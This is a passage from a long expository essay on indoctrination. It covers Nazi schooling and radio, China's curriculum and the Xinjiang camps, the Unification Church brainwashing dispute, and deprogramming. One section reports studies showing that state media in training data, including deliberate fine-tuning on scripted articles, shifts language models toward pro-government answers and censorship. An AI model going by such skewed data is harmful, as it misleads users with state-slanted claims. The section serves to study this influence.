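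Men born in the 1920s do not fit this pattern. They were no more likely than other men to be committed antisemites, although people born in that decade had spent more of their youth under the Nazis and held more hostile views on average. Voigtländer and Voth suspect that the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died. They found fewer surviving men of that age in places where antisemitic activity had been strongest, which supports this explanation. It is plausible, but it is needed to explain why no effect appeared in a group where one would have expected a large one.

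The main weakness of the study is that every child went to a Nazi school, so there is no comparison group of children who did not. The same children also lived through bombing, the loss of fathers and a foreign occupation, any of which could have shaped their views. Voigtländer and Voth attribute the increased antisemitism to the schools and the Hitler Youth partly by elimination, since the number of radio subscribers, cinema seats and party members per head in a town did not predict how much more antisemitic its Nazi-era children became.

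A town's older political history did predict how strongly being born in the 1930s affected antisemitism. From the 1890s, parties with an exclusively anti-Jewish program ran in national elections, and in some districts they won more than 40 percent of the vote. The study's estimates imply that being born in the 1930s raised the chance of committed antisemitism by about 4 percentage points in towns where these parties had won no votes before the First World War, and by about 8 points where they had averaged 10 percent.

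Children born in 1932 must have learned the prejudice already present in 1912 from the people around them, so their lessons at school either matched what they heard at home or clashed with it. Alfons Heck, who rose to a high position in the Hitler Youth, later wrote that children born into Nazism never had a chance unless their parents were brave enough to pass on their opposition, and that few were.

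### Radio before and after 1933

Until 1929, German radio broadcast mostly culture and education. Then the government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, added political news slanted in its favor and denied airtime to the Nazis and the Communists. When Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933, the Nazis took over the stations and reversed their political slant.

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares election results in districts with stronger and weaker radio reception, which the researchers predicted from the location and power of the transmitters. The effect of reception changed direction when the programs did, even when the researchers held signal strength constant. Places with good reception may also differ in other ways that affect voting, such as being more urban, but a fixed difference of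 that kind would be unlikely to help the Nazis' opponents in one election and the Nazis in another.

Adena and colleagues estimated that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 percent of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2 percent. They estimated that in March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasting, the party would have won 41.0 percent without radio instead of 43.9 percent. They also calculated persuasion rates, the share of the audience that changed its behavior because of what it heard. Assuming four voters listened to each subscribed set, the rate was 36.8 percent for the Weimar government's message in 1930 and 9.8 percent for the Nazis' in 1933. The Nazi campaign was shorter and aimed at poor workers, who seldom owned radios, and it is easier to talk voters out of supporting a party than into it, so the gap does not prove that the Weimar government made better propaganda.

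Once the dictatorship was secure, elections no longer measured public opinion, so the evidence for this period comes from how people treated Jews. Deportations before 1942 mostly followed denunciations by ordinary Germans. Places where the radio signal was one standard deviation stronger, a typical difference between places, had 21 percent more deportations. Towns with better reception also sent more antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

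These averages combine opposite effects. Radio increased deportations and letters most in places with a long history of antisemitism, which the researchers traced as far back as massacres of Jews during the Black Death of 1348–1350. In places with a sizable Jewish community but no such history, better reception was associated with fewer of both. This decrease suggests that the broadcasts put some listeners off. If they had changed no one's mind and only signaled to antisemites that nobody would punish them, radio should have had no effect in the more tolerant places, or increased both slightly.

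The data are limited because they show how people in each place acted, not what individual listeners believed. A medieval massacre is also a very distant measure of opinion in the 1930s, although votes for extreme nationalists in 1924 suggest that the same kind of places were most receptive.

Adena and colleagues found that radio had a sizable effect at the time, but Voigtländer and Voth found no lasting effect on people who had been children then. Perhaps broadcasts affect adults' votes and denunciations for a while without shaping anyone's lifelong outlook. Or perhaps radio added little for children who heard the same message at school every day.

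Voigtländer and Voth attribute to Goebbels, the propaganda minister, the view that propaganda works only if it broadly agrees with what people already think, and both studies support it. The prison instructors relied on something similar when they turned a priest's own belief in service against him. But the studies found different effects where the audience disagreed with the message. In towns without an antisemitic tradition, schooling still worked, though less well, while radio backfired. Age could explain the difference, since six-year-olds, unlike adult radio listeners, had hardly any opinions with which to resist the message.

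### A new textbook in China

Between 2004 and 2010, China's provinces adopted, in different years, a new school curriculum that the government openly intended to shape young people's ideology. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used the differences in timing to estimate its effect on students' attitudes. If one province switched in 2004 and another in 2007, students who started in 2003 and 2005 would have used different books in the first province but the same old books in the second. If attitudes differed more between the two years in the first province than in the second, the new books would probably be the cause, because nationwide events would have affected both provinces.

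Cantoni and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University. Those who had studied the new curriculum trusted government officials more, viewed China's governance more favorably and were more skeptical of free markets. Their views of democracy and political participation had also changed. The evidence that they behaved differently was mixed.

This is the cleanest design of the three, but it answers a narrower question. Both groups had gone through state schooling, so the comparison measures the effect of replacing one version of the official message with another. The total effect of growing up with that message could be much larger. The students attended one of the most selective universities in China, and the reform had also changed the entrance exams they took to get in. They had practiced the approved answers for years, and it is hard to tell from a questionnaire whether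 they believed those answers or had only learned them well. The survey also took place only a few years after they left school.

Still, the reform changed what students said they believed without confinement or struggle sessions. It cannot have needed many more people, because teachers were going to teach the course anyway.

### How fast East Germans converged

The division of Germany provided evidence on how such changes wear off. East and West Germans shared a country until 1945, after which only the East Germans lived under Communism, until 1990. In *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) found that after reunification East Germans favored state intervention more than West Germans did, especially older East Germans, who had lived under Communism longest. The difference remained after they adjusted for people's economic incentives, so poverty does not account for it.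 The gap was closing, and they estimated that it would disappear in one to two generations.

That estimate now looks too short. According to *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023), East Germans still wanted more redistribution than West Germans 27 years after reunification, and convergence had slowed considerably. East Germans born after reunification seem to have picked up part of this preference from their parents.

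Neither study separates the effect of indoctrination from other causes. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary by the American research organization NBER, mentions Communist teaching in schools as one possible cause. But people who had relied on the state for jobs and housing for forty-five years might well have come to expect it to provide for them without being taught to. Support for redistribution is also not an injury that people need to recover from, so the figure is best read as measuring how long a difference in upbringing lasts.

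Within a few years, most of Lifton's prisoners turned against what they had learned, far faster than East Germans' views changed. The prisoners had gone back to families and churches that rejected those ideas, while East Germans went through reunification with relatives and neighbors who had all grown up with the same ideas.

### Xinjiang since 2017

Starting in 2017, the Chinese state returned to mass confinement in Xinjiang, in the far west of the country. The authorities detained Uyghurs, Kazakhs and members of other mostly Muslim minorities in camps, usually without trial. Outside estimates commonly start at about a million people, and the government has never published a figure. Officials called the program "transformation through education".

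The police chose detainees partly by using the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a database that combined information from checkpoints, phones, cameras and home visits. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the phone app that officers used with it and found that the app directed them to investigate people for lawful behavior, such as avoiding their neighbors or using an unusual amount of electricity. According to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published that November, the platform produced 24,412 names of "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and put another 706 in criminal detention.

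The same leak contained a 2017 directive on running the camps. It ordered staff to double-lock the doors, leave no blind spots in the video surveillance and prevent escapes. Detainees were to stay for at least a year, study Mandarin and ideology, and earn points for their behavior. Staff were to encourage "repentance and confession". Much of this resembles Vincent's treatment in his Shanghai cell. Another leaked document, called the Karakax List, covers 311 detainees from one county. The grounds for detention include wearing a veil, applying for a passport and having too many children. Officials considered the conduct of a detainee's family when deciding on release.

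The UN human rights office published its assessment on August 31, 2022, after interviewing 40 people, 26 of whom had been detained or had worked in the facilities. It judged their accounts of torture and ill-treatment credible, and concluded that the detentions were arbitrary and discriminatory and might amount to crimes against humanity.

China describes the camps as vocational training centers that taught Mandarin, law and job skills and turned people away from extremism. The attacks it cites in support of this account were real. In 2014, assailants with knives killed 31 people at Kunming's railway station, and the government blamed separatists from Xinjiang. The government says its program ended such attacks, and in December 2019 Xinjiang's chairman announced that all the trainees had "graduated". Chinese officials called the leaked documents fabrications and the UN assessment disinformation.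 However, locked doors and orders to prevent escapes are hard to reconcile with ordinary schooling.

Nobody can say how many detainees changed their beliefs. No independent researcher can run a survey in Xinjiang, and a resident who gave an honest answer might endanger relatives. As with Lifton's refugees in Hong Kong, only those who have left can speak freely. Camp officials gave detainees points for study and confession, but these measure compliance. Even if the government is right that there have been no attacks, that only shows how people behave under intense policing. A researcher would need to measure beliefs after the pressure had ended, as Voigtländer and Voth did after the Nazi regime fell.

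### State media and what language models say

Governments now also influence what people read from chatbots, mostly without having planned it. The large language models behind chatbots learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. If a state fills the web in its language with its own message and removes criticism, models learn from what is left.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced this process for China. They searched the Chinese part of a widely used public collection of training text for long overlaps with newspaper articles that followed government scripts and with articles from a Party study app. About 1.6 percent of the documents matched, roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning certain political leaders and institutions, as many as 24 percent matched. Only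 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so most of the official wording had spread to other pages, where readers would not recognize its origin.

To test whether such text can change a model, the researchers gave Llama 2, a small open model, additional training on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. After 64,000, it called China a democracy, whereas the original model had called it an autocratic country. Training on unscripted state-controlled news or a random sample of Chinese web pages had a weaker effect. The effect carried over most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the training text.

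No outsider can retrain commercial models in this way, so Waight and colleagues asked them the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favorable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time, and about half the time for questions unrelated to China. When another model judged the answers, the figure was 84.0 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus, the larger models in the test, so greater capability did not remove the difference.

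Chinese-language writing might favor China for reasons unrelated to propaganda, such as ordinary patriotism. To address this, the researchers compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its main language. The less free a country's press, the more answers in its language tended to favor its government, compared with answers in English. This is only a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. But it is what one would expect if media control were responsible, and patriotism alone would not obviously produce it.

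Companies had retired all of these models by the time the study appeared. Messing (2026), one of the study's authors, repeated the main tests on newer models. Across 38 countries, less press freedom was strongly associated with more pro-government answers (a correlation of −0.89). Every newer model still favored China's leaders and institutions more in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, favored them heavily in both languages.

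*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) covers nine models that handle both images and text. The share of answers with a state-aligned framing was higher for Chinese prompts than for English ones, by 3.2 to 26.3 percentage points depending on the model. The gap appeared in models from inside and outside China, which suggests that the language of the prompt is itself a cause.

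Developers can also censor a model's answers. Chinese AI services must register with the government before they launch, and their models often decline to answer political questions. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter and less accurate answers, though the difference was smaller for less sensitive questions. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports refusal rates of 30 to 60 percent for Chinese models and at most 3 percent for Western ones.

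Refusal can depend on language as well. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the conversation when asked the same questions in Chinese. One Chinese model, GLM-Z1, answered accurately about the Tiananmen massacre in English but refused to discuss it in Chinese. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports very high refusal rates in Russian for two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, on questions about political figures. But refusal rates are a poor measure of slant. Several of the nine image-and-text models refused more often in English, although all nine were more state-aligned in Chinese.

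Speakers of smaller languages may be more exposed to state media. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that state media supply 17.8 percent of the Uyghur web pages in a large training dataset, the highest share of any language they examined, compared with 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages. The count includes outlets from every country, so it does not show how much of the Uyghur text comes from Chinese state media. They also tested models that look up documents before answering. When a model retrieved a country's state media, its answers about disputed territory moved toward that country's claims, and the shift was largest for articles in English, which governments write for foreign readers.

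All this research measures what models write, and none of it shows that readers came to agree. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published by Good Authority, Waight's team said they had no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence models, though they expect governments to try.

Developers can remove some state propaganda from training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports filtering Russian text on subjects where Russian law suppresses every view except the state's. Independent publishers may be unintentionally making the problem worse by blocking the programs that collect training text. Li and colleagues found that state media made up only about 0.2 percent of English web pages in 2025, but the portion of it from outlets under government editorial control had risen from 39 percent in 2013 to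 93 percent. The sharp rise at the end came mainly because independent public broadcasters had begun to block these programs.

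## The Unification Church and the dispute over brainwashing

The Unification Church recruited young adults by inviting them to dinner. They could refuse or go home afterwards, whereas a government can require children to attend its schools. Sun Myung Moon, a Korean evangelist, founded the church in Seoul in 1954. He taught that Jesus had died before he could marry and raise a sinless family, and that a second Messiah, born in Korea, would finish the task. His followers took this Messiah to be Moon. After he toured the United States in the early 1970s, the church attracted young Americans and Europeans, most of them white, middle-class and well educated. They spent long hours selling flowers and looking for recruits, and Moon matched them with spouses they had often only just met.

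In *The Unification Church*, the British sociologist Eileen Barker (2018) describes a survey from the late 1970s that asked just over a thousand Americans about 155 well-known people. Only 1 percent admitted to admiring Moon, and more respondents said they did not admire him than said so of anyone else except the murderer Charles Manson. Many parents could not imagine why a promising student would give up a career for such a man, and concluded that the church had brainwashed their children.

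### A weekend at the camp

Two people who disliked the church wrote unusually detailed accounts of its recruiting. *Autobiography of a Former Moonie* (Scharff, 1985) draws on the author's four years as a member, during which he lectured at the church's seminary in Barrytown, New York. *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (Galanti, 1984) describes an anthropologist's weekend at Camp K in Northern California, where she pretended to have come across the church by chance.

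Recruitment began when a member started a friendly conversation on a campus or in the street and asked what the other person valued and hoped to do in life. Scharff thought the members' affection was real, but they also used the answers to choose what to talk about. An idealist would hear about the world's problems, and someone more self-centered about personal happiness. The member might deny being religious. The Spectator (1981) described a young Finnish woman who had been in London for only a few weeks when another Finn stopped her, said her nose showed she was Finnish, and gave her a leaflet. The young woman joined almost at once.

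Members then invited the guest to dinner, where five or six smiling people met the guest at the door. By the end of the evening they were suggesting a weekend in the country. Anyone who wanted to leave the camp early had to hitchhike, because the bus did not return until the weekend was over. Newcomers were not supposed to talk to each other, and members sat between them at lectures. Some members waited for guests outside the bathroom. The day ran from seven in the morning until almost midnight and left little time to think.

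Accounts of the physical conditions disagree. A newspaper reporter quoted in ICSA's *Coping with Triggers* arrived at a camp at three in the morning, and the leaders woke everyone at half past six for calisthenics. Galanti, who had expected to go hungry and short of sleep, got up at half past eight or nine and ate three meals and two snacks a day. Staff told her immediately that she was dealing with the Unification Church, a connection the San Francisco center had been notorious for hiding, so she may have seen a milder version of the weekend.

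The lectures explained the origin of evil, the mission of Jesus and the purpose of history in about three days. When it snowed at Barrytown, Scharff would point out the window and ask why people's hearts couldn't be as clean as the snowflakes. Nobody had an answer, and he used the feeling this produced to make the doctrine seem true. At Camp K, the group sang before and after each lecture. Galanti silently criticized the lectures, which she thought were aimed at third-graders, and none of her beliefs changed.

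The members' company was what affected her. They practiced what people called "love bombing", giving a guest a great deal of praise and attention. One called her one of the most open people she had ever met. Galanti recognized the technique but still enjoyed the compliment. When she mentioned she liked to dance, the group had her choreograph a number for the talent show, and at least a dozen people told her how great it was. On Saturday evening everyone had to name the best part of the day. She had most enjoyed the volleyball, but the others were naming lectures, so she said she had liked meeting so many nice people.

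This was compliance on a very small scale, and nobody had threatened her. By Sunday she felt guilty about deceiving two women she had come to like. She told the friend who picked her up, a former member, that she had had a great time, and asked him to remind her what was so bad about the Moonies.

At the end of the weekend, members urged guests to stay for a longer seminar. If a guest wanted to go home and think it over, members replied that the experience would look crazy from their old life, and that only someone who had tried the new life could judge it. Scharff called this a double bind, because guests had to accept the new life before they were considered qualified to reject it. At the camp in Boonville, California, Chris Edwards became a full-time member barely six weeks after his first dinner. When he phoned home, a member listened in with her ear close to his, according to The New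 York Review of Books.

Much of this resembles the group cells in Chinese prisons. The newcomer was surrounded by people who agreed with each other, and was paired with someone who seemed similar. Galanti's "spiritual father" told her that he too had been a schoolteacher. But the church offered affection from the start, while Vincent's cellmates withheld it until he confessed. Guests who disliked the place could also leave, though not always easily. One visitor who insisted on leaving Barrytown after a week waited for a taxi that members had promised to call but never did. The visitor then called one, but when it arrived, a backpack had gone missing.

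### How many guests joined

*The Last Twentieth Century Book Club* (Jolly, 2015) recounts that in 1974 Barker was invited to a scientific conference whose founder turned out to be Moon. A member of the church later asked whether she would study the movement if it gave her access. She spent about two years securing her terms, which included public research funding and a complete list of British members, from which she could randomly choose people to interview. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also lived in the church's centers for days or weeks at a time and gave questionnaires to members and to comparison groups of outsiders. *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* (Field) lists 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend one.

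In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) explains that she tracked more than a thousand people who attended residential workshops in the London area during 1979. This count was the most important part of the study for the brainwashing dispute. It included everyone who came to the workshops, whereas a therapist sees only the members who later seek help.

Her results have circulated in more than one version. She published them in her book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) and in a 1989 guide to new religions. *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’* repeats the figures from the guide. Wikipedia's article *The Making of a Moonie* quotes a summary of the same research by the economist Laurence Iannaccone.

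| Group | Barker's 1989 figures | Iannaccone's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop guests who joined for more than a week | 8 percent | Fewer than 25 percent |
| Workshop guests who were full-time members after one year | Not given | 5 percent |
| Workshop guests who were members after two years | Under 4 percent | Not given |
| People who visited a center at least once and remained | At most 1 in 1,000 by the mid-1980s | Fewer than 1 in 200 after two years |

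Sexton's *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (1984), a review of Barker's first book, gives 10 percent for those who joined for more than a week and 4 percent for full-time members two years later. These are close to the 1989 figures. Iannaccone's "fewer than 25 percent" is technically correct, since the figures are 8 and 10 percent, but it could lead a reader to think the weekend was two or three times as effective as it was. His other numbers are plausible. Five percent after one year falls between Barker's figures for one week and two years. If 4 percent of workshop guests stayed for two years, and at least eight people visited a center for each one who went on to a workshop, then fewer than 1 in 200 visitors would have stayed that long. Barker's 1 in 1,000 refers to a later date, when more members had left.

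Out of 1,000 guests, then, about 900 had nothing more to do with the church, about 80 joined for more than a week, and fewer than 40 were still members two years later. The American psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 potential converts in the United States around the same time, and Barker calls his results remarkably similar to hers. Ten percent of his group is only about ten people, so his study supports the rough size of her figure but cannot make it more precise.

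Both studies may be poor guides to Boonville. The psychologist Michael Langone (2005), one of the critics, describes the recruiting there as systematic and relatively effective, and reports that some English members thought the Americans were fanatics. The Americans also seem to have relied more on deception. According to Sexton, 18 percent of American members said they had learned only after joining that the church was Moon's. Galanter thought, based on conversations with members around the country, that about half of new recruits in the early 1970s had joined through some kind of deception.

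### What the attrition rules out

Barker concluded that the church's techniques were "neither irresistible nor irreversible", and her figures support this. Nine in ten guests did not join, and more than half of those who joined left within two years. She also found that most of the first generation born into the church had left it.

The workshop's influence on the people who stayed is harder to measure, because Barker had no comparison group of similar people who learned about the church without attending a workshop. Suppose members had instead given the 1,000 guests a book of Moon's teachings and left them alone. If 35 of them had still joined and stayed two years, the workshop had almost no effect, but if none had, it persuaded nearly 40 people to give up their careers for at least two years, a large effect for a workshop lasting a few days. Barker thought the truth lay much closer to rational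 choice than to irresistible brainwashing, based on both the count and what members told her about their reasons. Many were looking for a purpose, which the church offered them.

The best-known defender of the opposite view was Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist who had interviewed nearly 300 current and former members of such groups. In a 1979 article that Langone quotes, she argued that social and psychological pressures in the groups "constrict attention, limit personal relationships, and devalue reasoning", whether or not anyone intended this. Richardson, in *A Critique of “Brainwashing” Claims About New Religious Movements*, calls such views "second generation" theories, because in them affection and guilt take the place of physical force. Some supporters of these theories think the newer methods work better than force did.

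Singer appealed to the research of Lifton and Schein, but the prisoners they studied had faced chains and hunger, and very few had converted for good. Opponents found it absurd that kindness could succeed where such treatment had failed. Kelman's experiment with schoolchildren weakens this objection, because those under heavier pressure agreed more in public but changed their opinions less. A guest who chose to come to the workshop and liked the people there had less reason to resist than a prisoner did. This shows only that Singer's claim is possible, and Barker's count gives no sign that kindness worked on most people.

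Steven Hassan, a former member who became a counselor, describes in *Cults, Authoritarian Control, and the Fight for Democracy* how he was recruited after a group of women approached him at college. He later developed the BITE model, which analyzes how a group controls its members' behavior, information, thoughts and emotions. The model lists methods but cannot by itself show how well they work. According to *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’*, Hassan recruited two people in his first three months, when the target was one new person per member per month. If every member had met that target, a church of 500 would have grown to two million in a year. Barker doubts that the Unification Church ever had more than a few thousand members in the West.

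Langone replied that Barker had been attacking a theory most clinicians did not hold. She had defined mind control as leaving its victims unable to decide for themselves whether to join. Langone thought this fairly described what some vocal laymen believed, but said most mental health professionals saw conversion as an interaction between a person and a group. If he was right, high attrition refutes the laymen's view but not Singer's more moderate claims. But the kind of influence Singer described is also harder to distinguish from ordinary social life. Galanti, who thought the church did real damage, decided that what she had seen was best described as socialization, the process by which every child learns the ways of its family.

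Introvigne (2026) is less conciliatory. In *Global Anti-Cultism and the Return of “Brainwashing” Theories*, he compares brainwashing theory to a belief that the earth is flat and considers it a pretext for repressing unpopular religions, most recently in the Japanese court decisions dissolving the Unification Church. The numbers support his case against "irresistible mental manipulation", but they do not show that the church's methods had no effect or did no harm.

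Each side has accused the other of bias, with some reason. Hassan counts Introvigne among the scholars who frequently defend high-control groups. The sociologist Stephen Kent told Hassan that the Unification Church had offered Kent expenses-paid trips to lavish conferences when he was a graduate student. Barker (1986) acknowledged in *Religious Movements* that scholars had long argued over whether to attend such conferences, and she defended going. In 1995 she admitted that social scientists had sometimes withheld damaging information about new religions because they feared that others would use it to justify kidnapping members. On the other side, Singer earned a considerable share of her income from court cases about cults, according to a 1991 article by Richardson. Barker also pointed out that supporters of the brainwashing theory had rarely studied current members and relied heavily on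 people whom deprogrammers had persuaded to leave.

These loyalties could lead a sympathetic researcher to overlook pressure at a workshop, or a hostile one to see it in an ordinary sing-along. They would have much less effect on a count of how many of the 1979 guests were members in 1981.

### Staying in

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki defended the idea of brainwashing in a 1998 paper, agreeing with Kent that it was a technique for "retaining members not for obtaining members". On this view, the fact that 900 of Barker's guests went home is only weak evidence against brainwashing, because it works on people who have already joined, by raising their exit costs (everything they would lose by leaving).

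Leaving could quickly become harder. New members heard about Abraham's willingness to sacrifice his son, and then about giving up their car, their stereo and their savings. Many had dropped out of college. In time a member's friends, work and marriage might all depend on the church. While living in the centers, Barker noticed that members found it hard to discuss their doubts with anyone. They believed outsiders belonged to Satan's world, and other members might feel obliged to report the doubts. Members sometimes talked to Barker because she was neither a member nor quite an outsider.

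Members' commitment could also become extreme. In December 1973, during the Watergate scandal, the church sent about 1,200 members to a Christmas tree ceremony in Washington. Scharff was one of eight men chosen to lift President Nixon onto their shoulders and carry him through the streets, so that the American people would take him back. A Secret Service agent threw Scharff back into the crowd twice. Scharff tried again even though he was sure the agent would shoot him. Yet he later went back to Princeton to study religion and left the church in 1976.

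Zablocki's theory is hard to test against the available numbers. Most of Barker's joiners left within two years, so exit costs did not keep them in the church. Zablocki could answer that these costs had not yet had time to build up, in which case members should become less likely to leave the longer they have belonged. But the same pattern would appear without any manipulation, because those who disliked the life would leave early and those who enjoyed it would stay. Most children born into the church also left, which is harder for him to explain because their families were members and their exit costs should have been high.

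A better test would look for members who privately wanted to leave and stayed because of what they would lose. Such people may well have existed, but Kelman would call their behavior compliance. Fear of such losses can explain why someone stays in a group without showing that the person's values have changed.

### When nobody could leave: Jonestown

A few months before Barker began tracking her guests, the Peoples Temple became the most infamous example of the harm a religious group could do. Its leader, Jim Jones, was an ordained minister who had moved many of his followers to Jonestown, a settlement in the jungle of Guyana. In November 1978, Congressman Leo Ryan came to investigate, and gunmen killed him and four others at a nearby airstrip. Within hours, Jones and more than 900 followers were dead, nearly 300 of them under 17. Barker describes adults squirting cyanide into the babies'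 throats, then poisoning the older children, and finally lining up to drink it themselves. The community had rehearsed this several times.

Much of the public took Jonestown as proof that cults could control minds. In a Gallup poll that December, 98 percent of Americans said they had heard or read about Jonestown. The following month, researchers surveyed Washington residents about several religious movements, including one the researchers had made up. One in ten claimed to have heard of the invented group, and more than a quarter had an unfavorable opinion of it. Almost a third were willing to see cult members forced to rejoin their families.

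But Jonestown provides little evidence about persuasion alone. The settlement was remote and had armed guards, and according to early accounts, which Barker repeated, several people were shot while trying to escape into the jungle. The children did not choose to die, and nobody knows how many of the adults did. When people have no way out, attrition cannot measure how convinced they are. Jones's influence had helped to bring many of them to Guyana, and once they were there he also had physical control over them. Schein's term coercive persuasion fits this better than it fits a weekend at Camp K, where guests who wanted to leave could at least wait for the bus.

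### Deprogramming, counseling and leaving alone

Some parents believed that brainwashed people could not free themselves without outside help. From the early 1970s, they hired "deprogrammers" to seize their adult children and hold them until they renounced the group. This could cost tens of thousands of dollars. The best-known deprogrammer, Ted Patrick, was a former boxer who claimed to have rescued 1,000 young people, according to Time's *The Darker Side of Sun Moon*.

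Deprogramming was closer to Schein's coercive persuasion than anything that happened at the church's workshops. Jolly describes the deprogramming of Chris Carlson in November 1978. Three men who had come with his mother grabbed him outside his apartment and took him to a motel. Carlson said afterwards that on the third day he had his first real thought in a year and a half. He may have been right, but he had also spent three days in a room with people who all agreed with each other and would not let him go until he agreed too.

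Supporters of deprogramming pointed to its results. *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'* cites deprogrammers' own reported success rate of 65 percent, and quotes critics who say that a larger share of members left without help. Barker's figures do not quite support the critics. Of those who joined for more than a week, somewhat over half had left after two years, or about 60 percent by Sexton's numbers, though the share may have passed 65 percent later. Deprogramming was faster, but many of the people it removed would have left anyway. Barker also reports that members who returned to the church after a deprogramming were often more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents.

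In Britain, a committee member of FAIR, a group that opposed cults, was convicted in 1987 of kidnapping and injuring a Scientologist he had tried to deprogram. By 1994 FAIR had decided that deprogramming was unacceptable. Hassan, who had taken part in deprogrammings in the late 1970s, came to favor exit counseling, in which the member agrees to talk and can end the conversation. Exit counseling might cover much the same content as deprogramming. When Galanti asked a former deprogrammer what she did in a session, the woman said she did exactly what she had been doing in their interview. She had been reminding Galanti of things about the church that a pleasant weekend had made Galanti forget.

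How people left also affects what they tell researchers. Langone compared his survey of about 300 former members of various groups with an earlier survey of 426 people by Conway, Siegelman and Coggins. Both teams found people through personal contacts, but the earlier team relied more on organizations of worried parents.

| | Conway and colleagues (1986) | Langone (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Deprogrammed | 70 percent | 13 percent |
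| Left without any intervention | Not given | 60 percent |
| Former Unification Church members | 44 percent | 5 percent |
| Average age at joining | 21 | 24.8 |
| Average years in the group | 2.7 | 6.7 |

Neither survey drew a random sample, so neither can show how former members in general left. But the gap between 70 and 13 percent shows how much the result depends on whom researchers ask. Barker reports that people who had been deprogrammed condemned their old groups more harshly than those who left on their own. Deprogrammers may have taught them to see their experience that way, or parents may have intervened in the worst cases. The surveys cannot separate these explanations.

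They are no better at showing how long distress lasts. Barker reported that psychological tests gave little sign that members or former members were abnormal, and Iannaccone concluded that nearly everyone who left was unharmed. Clinicians, however, saw former members in serious trouble. Both could be true, since most people who joined left fairly soon and had little to recover from, whereas a therapist was more likely to meet someone who had stayed for many years. One person left the Unification Church after ten years with no usable job skill except typing, and found ordinary life shallow and empty after the fervor of the church. A counselor with no special knowledge of cults helped by encouraging an old ambition to write novels.

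## Large-group trainings, multilevel marketing and NXIVM

The Unification Church offered its guests a cheap weekend and then asked them to give up their careers. Companies selling self-improvement or a business opportunity charged customers at the start but didn't interfere with most of their lives. Customers kept their jobs and usually slept at home, so the companies had only a few long days or weekly meetings in which to change them.

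### A weekend in a hotel ballroom

In the encounter groups of the 1960s, strangers met to tell each other frankly what they felt. Larger, more commercial courses grew out of these groups. *Evaluating a Large Group Awareness Training* (Fisher, Silver and colleagues) describes the courses as programs that profit-making organizations offer to the general public. The most successful was est, or Erhard Seminars Training, and *Large Group Awareness Trainings* (Langone, 1998) says that many others descended from it. Werner Erhard, a former salesman, started est in 1971 and replaced it in the mid-1980s with a milder course called the Forum, which survives as the Landmark Forum.

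The est training took about sixty hours over two weekends. Some 250 people sat in rows in a hotel ballroom, where the trainer told them to give up their watches, sit apart from anyone they knew, speak only when called on, and wait to use the toilet until a break, which might be hours away. Sessions often ran past midnight. The trainer told participants that their lives didn't work and swore at those who argued. Participants stood up with a microphone and described a failed marriage or a violent father, and the room applauded each of them. The trainer repeatedly said that people are responsible for everything in their lives. On the last night he asked the participants who had "got it".

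The Landmark Forum dropped most of the insults and relaxed the rules. It lasts three days, from morning until about ten at night, plus an evening session a few days later. *The Children of EST* (Denison 1994), a dissertation on the Forum, found that the training had a definite curriculum. One of its ideas is the "racket", a standing complaint about someone that lets a person keep feeling in the right. Between sessions, participants phone a parent or former spouse to give up such a complaint, then tell the room how the call went. Leaders encourage them to bring friends and relatives to the evening session, where the guests hear these stories and can sign up, so customers do most of the company's recruiting without pay.

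The public confession and long hours were similar to those in Vincent's cell in Shanghai. But people who confessed in the ballroom did not have to live with those who had heard them, and anyone who found the trainer ridiculous could go home and say so to a spouse.

### What the trainings changed

Graduates often said that the course had transformed their lives. This is weak evidence, because people tend to sign up when things are going badly, and many would have felt better a few months later anyway. To address this, Fisher and colleagues asked people who had registered for the Forum to nominate friends of similar age and background who had not. Both groups filled in questionnaires on their mood, health, self-esteem and satisfaction with life some weeks before the course, some weeks after it, and about a year and a half later.

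Shortly after the course, participants were more inclined than the comparison group to think that they controlled what happened to them, which is roughly what the Forum had taught them for several days. This was the only clear change the researchers found, and it had disappeared by the last questionnaire. They found no sign of lasting benefit or damage. The company that sold the Forum had commissioned the study, which makes the failure to find a benefit more credible than the failure to find harm. Because the study compared averages, it could also easily have missed a breakdown that happens to one customer in several hundred.

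An earlier study of encounter groups at Stanford University, by Morton Lieberman, Irvin Yalom and Matthew Miles, provides better evidence on harm. According to Kurzweil (1973), they attached the study to a three-credit course on race and prejudice, registered about 180 students and chose sixteen of the best-trained leaders from rival schools of group work. Other students, selected at random, served as a control group, and observers sat in on the meetings.

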